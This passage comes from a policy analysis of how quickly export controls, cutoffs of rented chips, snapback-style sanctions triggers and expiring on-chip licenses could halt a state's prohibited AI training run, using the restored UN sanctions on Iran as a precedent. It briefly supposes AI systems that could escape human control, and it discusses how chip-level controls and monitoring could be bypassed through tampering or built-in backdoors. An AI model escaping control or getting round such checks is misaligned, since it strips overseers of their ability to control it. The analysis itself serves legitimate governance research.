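| AI chips, for total computing power | At most 21 | Possibly in time | Possibly in time |
| AI chips, for the quality of the best models | More than 48 | Too late | Too late |

Export denial can affect a training run only by cutting off something the run needs before it ends. The more hopeful cases are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The fastest ones involved parts that factories used up every day, while a training run uses up little except electricity. Denial can also disrupt a half-built chip factory within weeks, but that factory's chips would have come too late for the run anyway.

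### New chips, spare parts and factory machines

A ban on chip sales takes away only the chips that the violator would have added. To see how much that matters, suppose its stock would have doubled every nine months, and that it would have put every new chip straight into the run. Nine months is the doubling time that Epoch AI found for the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter, so it is only a stand-in for the growth of one country's stock. Over a three-month run, the stock would have averaged

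(9 / (3 × ln 2)) × (2^(3/9) − 1) ≈ 1.125

times its starting size. If the ban begins on the first day, the run loses 1 − 1/1.125, or about 11%, of the computing it would have had.

The result doesn't depend much on the growth rate. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year in 2023, and at that rate the loss would be about 21%. China's stock was growing more slowly. Before the November 2026 rule on rented chips, the Institute for Progress expected it to rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, as reported by 정 (2026) in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. At that rate, a three-month run would lose about 8%.

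The violator could also use its own chips to make up the loss. If it trains on 40% of them and serves customers with the rest, moving another 5% of its chips to training would replace the missing 11%.

Denying spare parts and servicing does even less. At the failure rates estimated earlier, 9 to 17% a year, the attrition formula implies that the violator would lose 1 to 2% of its chips in the last 40 days of the shorter run and 4.4 to 8.2% in the last 184 days of the longer one.

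A ban on chipmaking machines wouldn't affect either run. The violator would have to install a new machine, make chips with it and put them into a data center before the run could use them. When the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, one commenter estimated that making the chips alone would realistically take six months.

The next table shows how many days late each run would finish if the denial took full effect on the day of the decision, which is day 60 of the shorter run and day 90 of the longer one. It also includes the loss of rented chips.

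| What the violator loses | Delay to the 100-day run | Delay to the nine-month run |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | 2 days | 50 days |
| Spare parts and servicing | Under half a day | 4 to 8 days |
| Chipmaking machines | None | None |
| Rented chips, if they do 30% of the work | 17 days | 79 days |

The 50-day figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the violator had planned to double the size of its cluster during the run and can't take chips from other users.

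### Switching off rented chips

Rented chips are the exception because their operator can end a customer's access within hours. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can also cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

If a violator loses access to rented computing that made up a share s of its total, the remaining work takes 1/(1 − s) times as long. A 100-day run that lost 30% of its computing on the first day would take 143 days. Estimates of the rented share of China's computing power range from 24%, an Institute for Progress figure cited by 정, to 37%, which is implied by ChinaTalk's count. Losing those shares on the first day would make a run 32% or 59% longer.

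But these are national averages, and a single run probably wouldn't be split that way. ChinaTalk doubts that developers can spread a large run over data centers in different countries. A violator would more likely train entirely at home or entirely abroad. Cutting off rented chips would stop a run abroad but have no effect on one at home.

Stopping the run would not necessarily destroy the work already done, because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model. A violator that had sent a recent copy home could continue training there. With half as many chips at home, the rest of the run would take twice as long.

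The legal order could take much longer to take effect than the switch-off would. The November 2026 rule gave data centers 90 days to get a license for existing customers. With the same grace period, an order issued on day 60 of the 100-day run would take effect on day 150, seven weeks after the model was finished. The grace period would also shorten the delay caused by an order issued on day 90 of the nine-month run, from 79 days to 40.

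Under US guidance issued in May 2026, data centers also did not have to stop using or servicing chips that may have arrived without a license, according to *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The November rule is broader because, according to Morrison Foerster, it also applies when a data center reassigns chips it already has to a restricted customer, even if the current owner played no part in the original sale.

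Stopping a run this way still depends on the foreign operator obeying. If the operator's own government protects it, the United States can only threaten penalties such as import restrictions, which also take time.

### Would a violator rely on rented chips?

Chinese developers have trained models abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and others were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers, and Moonshot later trained Kimi K3 abroad. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may even build a data center in the United States and use it from China. Washington could shut down such a data center more easily than one in any other country.

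But these companies believed they were acting legally and had little reason to expect a sudden cutoff. A government planning to break an agreement would have good reason to keep the run at home. The November rule is already pushing developers that way. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may move training to China and use foreign data centers to run finished models.

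A company acting alone has fewer choices. Benjamin Ho, the Maybank analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues, considers startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable to the rule, because they would have to rent chips from their Chinese rivals instead. American law would not reach those chips, but the Chinese government could order the rivals to stop renting them out. So cutting off rented chips could work well against a startup whose own government wanted to stop it, but badly against a state.

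### The next run

Denial could still be worthwhile if the violator wants more than one model. Epoch AI reports that the computing power used for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a violator trains on all its chips for 100 days and a ban then freezes its stock. A run five times as large would take 500 days. If algorithms improve threefold over the next year, the violator could reach the same capability in about 167 days. A complete ban would therefore slow its next model but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

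The ban would also limit how many copies of the finished model the violator could run, although the chips used for training would then be available to run them. This limit might loosen with time. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Some of that extra growth may have come from newer chips, which the violator couldn't buy.

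The violator's own chips may not be the only ones available. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips already help Chinese models spread. If the violator published its model for anyone to download, companies in other countries could run it on their own chips unless the agreement stopped them.

Some people would object that a single completed model may be what the agreement was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues mention AI systems that could make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction, or that could escape human control and cause damage worldwide. If the prohibited model is that dangerous, slowing work on its successor would come too late. A chip ban also cannot take back a finished model, which is a set of files that its owner can copy.

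How much this objection matters depends on what the finished model can do. Rhodium Group describes a dispute about full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human help. If self-improvement would quickly give the leader a decisive advantage, the first completed model might be enough to secure it, and denying chips for the next one would achieve little. If the effects would arrive gradually, the violator would need computing power for years, and a long embargo could deprive it of most of what it hoped to gain. Rhodium Group thinks full self-improvement isn't possible yet but may be close.

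### Denial as a threat

A threat of denial works without delay if it persuades a government not to start the run. It can also affect the violator's suppliers before any deadline. Within three weeks of the November 2026 rule, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that was delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nanos and colleagues add that data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Both happened more than two months before operators had to get a license or end the service.

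Those companies had a lot to lose from American penalties and fairly little to gain from any one customer. A government that has decided to build a prohibited model, by contrast, has probably already accepted the risk of an embargo and may have bought extra chips in advance.

The threat of an embargo is most useful before the run begins, when the government can avoid the embargo by keeping to the agreement. During the run, other governments can offer to lift the embargo if the violator stops, much as the United States lifted ZTE's ban in return for a settlement. But ZTE had stopped operating and needed a deal quickly. A violator whose data center is running normally can keep negotiating until the model is finished.

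A violator may also doubt that the others would follow through on export denial. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep the United States from fully committing to strict controls, and in 2025 the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule as part of a truce over rare earths. A violator could reasonably expect a similar bargain, particularly once it had the model.

### A violator that designs the chips

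So far the violator has been a country that depends on American chips. If the violator were the United States, other countries could deny it new chips but could do little about the ones it already has.

Several of them make things that American chip designers can't do without. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and two of them, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. If Taiwan alone stopped deliveries, most of the growth in American computing power would soon end.

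That would still be a ban on new chips, so it would have only the small effect on a current run calculated above. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would also take a large risk, because their chip industries use American technology that Washington could withhold in return. China could cut off rare earths again, but that would hurt American car factories long before it affected data centers.

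China is less protected, because Huawei designs its own AI chips but has relied on foreign memory, and SMIC relies on foreign machines. Denying either would reduce the number of chips China could make later, but it wouldn't slow a run on the chips already in Chinese data centers.

An American company that broke the agreement on its own would be much easier to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so the US government could order their cloud providers to switch those chips off. If the US government supported the run, no other country could give that order.

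## Can the lag be shortened by preparing before a violation?

Governments could save weeks or months by doing much of the work before anyone breaks an agreement. They could draft the export rules, agree on what would trigger them and limit how many chips each country holds. But faster rules alone wouldn't stop a training run on chips the violator already has. Other governments would need a way to withdraw or disable those chips, and the technology to do that inside the violator's own borders is still years away.

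| Preparation | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules drafted with allies | Removes rulemaking time | Possible now |
| Automatic trigger | Removes the decision to deny | Exists for UN sanctions on Iran, not for AI |
| Declared sites and inspections | Shorten detection | Possible now |
| Limits on chip stocks and production | Lengthen breakout | Need political agreement |
| Renting out chips abroad instead of selling them | Lets the operator withdraw them within hours | In use |
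| Chips that need renewed licenses | Let other governments disable chips a country owns | Need years of development |

### Rules drafted in advance

A standby rule would be an export control that governments write in advance and issue only after a violation. The American controls on Russia came close to this, because officials had drafted much of the text before the invasion.

A standby rule for AI would have to cover new chips, memory, chipmaking machines and rented computing from the first day, with no grace period. Allies would need matching rules ready under their own laws. Someone would have to update the text as new chips came out. Publishing the text would help deter potential violators, but it would also show them what to buy early.

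### The automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran

The best-known automatic trigger is in UN Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and lifted UN sanctions on the country. The procedure for restoring the sanctions, known as snapback, had three steps.

1. A country in the deal notifies the Council that Iran is seriously breaking its commitments.
2. Within 10 days, a Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, according to Skadden's *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’* (2025), a law firm's briefing.
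3. If the Council has not passed that resolution 30 days after the notification, the sanctions return.

Any of the Council's five permanent members can normally veto new sanctions. Under snapback, the sanctions returned unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them off, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China therefore couldn't stop the sanctions from returning.

| Date | Event |
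|---|---|
| 2019 | Iran stops carrying out its commitments, according to France |
| August 28, 2025 | Britain, France and Germany notify the Council |
| September 19, 2025 | Only four members vote to keep the sanctions lifted |
| September 27, 2025, 8 p.m. in New York | The sanctions return |
| October 2025 | The power to use snapback was due to expire |

The procedure ran on schedule. A UN note in AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025) lists six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 that applied again from that evening. They brought back an arms embargo, bans on enriching uranium and on work on nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, asset freezes, and limits on trade in goods with nuclear or missile uses, according to Nichols's *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (2025). Countries could also seize banned cargo. But Covington's *Reimposition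 of UN-mandated sanctions against Iran and additional EU and UK sanctions* (2025) notes that each UN member still had to restore the measures in its own law.

Most of the delay came before the 30 days began. In a United Nations record of a Council meeting, France dates Iran's violations to 2019, so the Europeans waited about six years to use the trigger, until it was about to expire. Even then, they offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. This kind of trigger is automatic only after someone chooses to start it. An AI agreement could leave less to choice by tying the trigger to an event that is easy to observe, such as a refusal to admit inspectors.

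Iran responded to snapback by saying it would suspend a deal with the UN's nuclear inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. If an AI violator did the same, other governments would know less about its next run.

### What happened to Iran's programs

The restored sanctions did no visible damage in the five months that followed. On September 29, two days after they took effect, shipments of sodium perchlorate, an ingredient of missile fuel, began arriving in Iran from China, KEYT reported. Iran had bought the chemical after its war with Israel in June. By the end of October it had received 2,000 tons, enough for about 500 missiles, according to *Western Intelligence Says Iran Is Rearming Despite UN Sanctions, With China’s Help* (Bell and Mezzofiore, 2025). It isn't clear that the sanctions covered this chemical, and one report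 on the trade is titled *Sanctions Gray Area Helping Iran To Replenish Missile Stockpile*. The United States says Russia also supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the arms embargo, according to VOA.

Iran was rebuilding its missile sites without the large mixers needed to make solid fuel, but this shortage predated snapback, and Iran could buy mixers from China, according to PBS's *AP report Iran begins rebuilding missile sites but key component is missing*.

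Nobody can measure the effect of the UN sanctions after February 2026, because the United States then went to war with Iran. Uranium enrichment is a poor test even before then, because Israel and the United States had bombed the nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States also had its own sanctions on Iran throughout, so the UN sanctions may have added little.

Weak enforcement probably mattered too. RFE/RL (2025) reported that Russia called the restored resolutions "null and void". A year later, the committee that oversees the sanctions had no chair or panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On September 17, 2026, Russia and China ended the mandate for independent monitoring (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). Even if a trigger puts sanctions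 into force without the consent of a target's main suppliers, those suppliers can keep selling.

### Deadlines in a draft AI agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets short deadlines but does not trigger sanctions automatically. A country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council orders an inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours. The Council can then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

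The Council must agree to inspections and sanctions by consensus, and it starts with two members, the United States and China. If either broke the agreement, it could block both measures. The draft would still let the other country act alone, normally starting with measures such as trade restrictions and using sabotage or military force only if those failed.

A clause modeled on snapback could solve the veto problem. Sanctions would take effect after a set number of days unless both countries voted to stop them, so the accused country could not block them alone. Both countries might refuse to sign for that reason.

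A 30-day procedure like Iran's would also be too slow. In the earlier example, other governments discovered a 100-day run on day 30 and took 30 days to decide, so the procedure would save no time. If they acted in five days, a ban on new chips would delay the run by about six days instead of two, and cutting off rented chips that did 30% of the work would delay it by 28 days instead of 17. Quick decisions therefore help much more when governments can take away chips already in use.

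### Limits on chip stocks

Fewer chips would mean a longer breakout. To make a Grok 4-size run last a year at 35% utilization, an agreement would have to limit the violator to

5 × 10^26 / (365 × 3 × 10^19) ≈ 46,000 H100s

China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside its borders, 39 times as many as this limit would allow. Meeting the limit would mean dismantling nearly all of them, which Scher and colleagues chose not to propose.

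The draft concentrates on finding and monitoring chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. The country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a country couldn't build up a secret reserve by reporting good chips as broken. The Executive Council could also limit annual production to prevent stockpiling.

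Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, even under favorable assumptions. A larger hidden site is more worrying. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. A site with about 10,000 could pass the treaty's limit in three or four days but would need four and a half years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. Limits on unmonitored chips therefore protect well against a secret frontier run, but much less against a government that openly takes over its declared data centers.

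Slower connections could make such a takeover harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests letting small groups of perhaps 128 chips exchange data freely while restricting the links between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology. But a violator could replace the cables, and developers are learning to train over slower links. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

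### Rented chips and expiring licenses

If a developer rents its AI chips, the provider can cut off access to them. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware and lists cloud providers' power to suspend customers among those that already work. The chips have to be outside the violator's territory, though, because a government can seize any data center within its borders, no matter who owns it.

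Engineers have proposed expiring licenses for chips a country owns. A small circuit on the chip would check for a signed permission and slow or stop the chip once the permission ran out. In one scheme Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal speed, so a run with 40 days left would need 4,000 days, or about 11 years. Like snapback, this makes denial the default, since the chips slow or stop unless other governments agree to renew the license.

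The license period would have to be short. A violator could renew its license just before the other governments decided to act, so the license might still have nearly its full period left. If they decided on day 60 of a 100-day run, only licenses lasting less than 40 days would be certain to expire before the run ended.

No AI chip has such a license today. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the work began in December 2026, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Adding a device to existing chips might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, but a year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chip controls.

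The methods that need little new technology mostly help with detection. Inspectors could start counting chips at once. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use, but they expect that violators could evade monitoring done by the chips themselves or by attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

Enforcement mechanisms are harder to secure than monitoring mechanisms. Ansari argues that a chip doesn't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, because altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. Such evidence could deter a state that wants to cheat secretly, but a state that has openly broken the agreement has no reason to hide its tampering, so the lock itself would have to withstand it.

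Many governments would also object to an off-switch that foreigners control, because the foreigners could use it in an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement through chips. That would prevent some abuse, but collecting the approvals could take too long to stop a short training run. Perhaps for these reasons, only four of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include an off-switch, and only two include limits on chip production.

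### Would the preparations hold up?

A state that expects to be cut off will prepare too, by stockpiling as Huawei did and by building its own industry as China is doing. The draft treaty tries to prevent this with its register, its production limits and a requirement that the Executive Council approve every transfer of chipmaking machines. Those rules would restrain a country only while it obeyed them or feared being caught by inspectors.

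Domestic chips are also a serious weakness of the licensing idea. By ChinaTalk's count, about half the computing power inside China comes from Chinese-made chips, and China could secretly build a backdoor into them to bypass the license. Ansari considers such a backdoor a greater danger than tampering with finished chips. Foreign inspectors would have to check the designs and the factories, and a country might refuse to show them either.

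Another objection is that governments trade controls away, as the United States did when it suspended its Affiliates Rule. Iran signed a memorandum with the United States on June 14, 2026 that ended the war and opened 60 days of talks, and sanctions relief was one of its demands afterward, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal as ‘snapback’ divide clouds path* (2026). Snapback makes such a bargain harder, because lifting the restored sanctions takes a new resolution that any permanent member of the Security Council can veto. That protects the sanctions from a hasty deal but also gives the target less reason to believe that stopping will bring relief.

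Other countries may also refuse to cooperate, as Russia and China did over Iran. Both argue that the UN sanctions expired with Resolution 2231, while the Europeans say the sanctions are in force, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The supply of AI chips is easier to control than that of missile fuel because it depends on few companies. But even if all the supplier countries cooperated, they couldn't stop the chips already running in a country that had refused to accept licenses.
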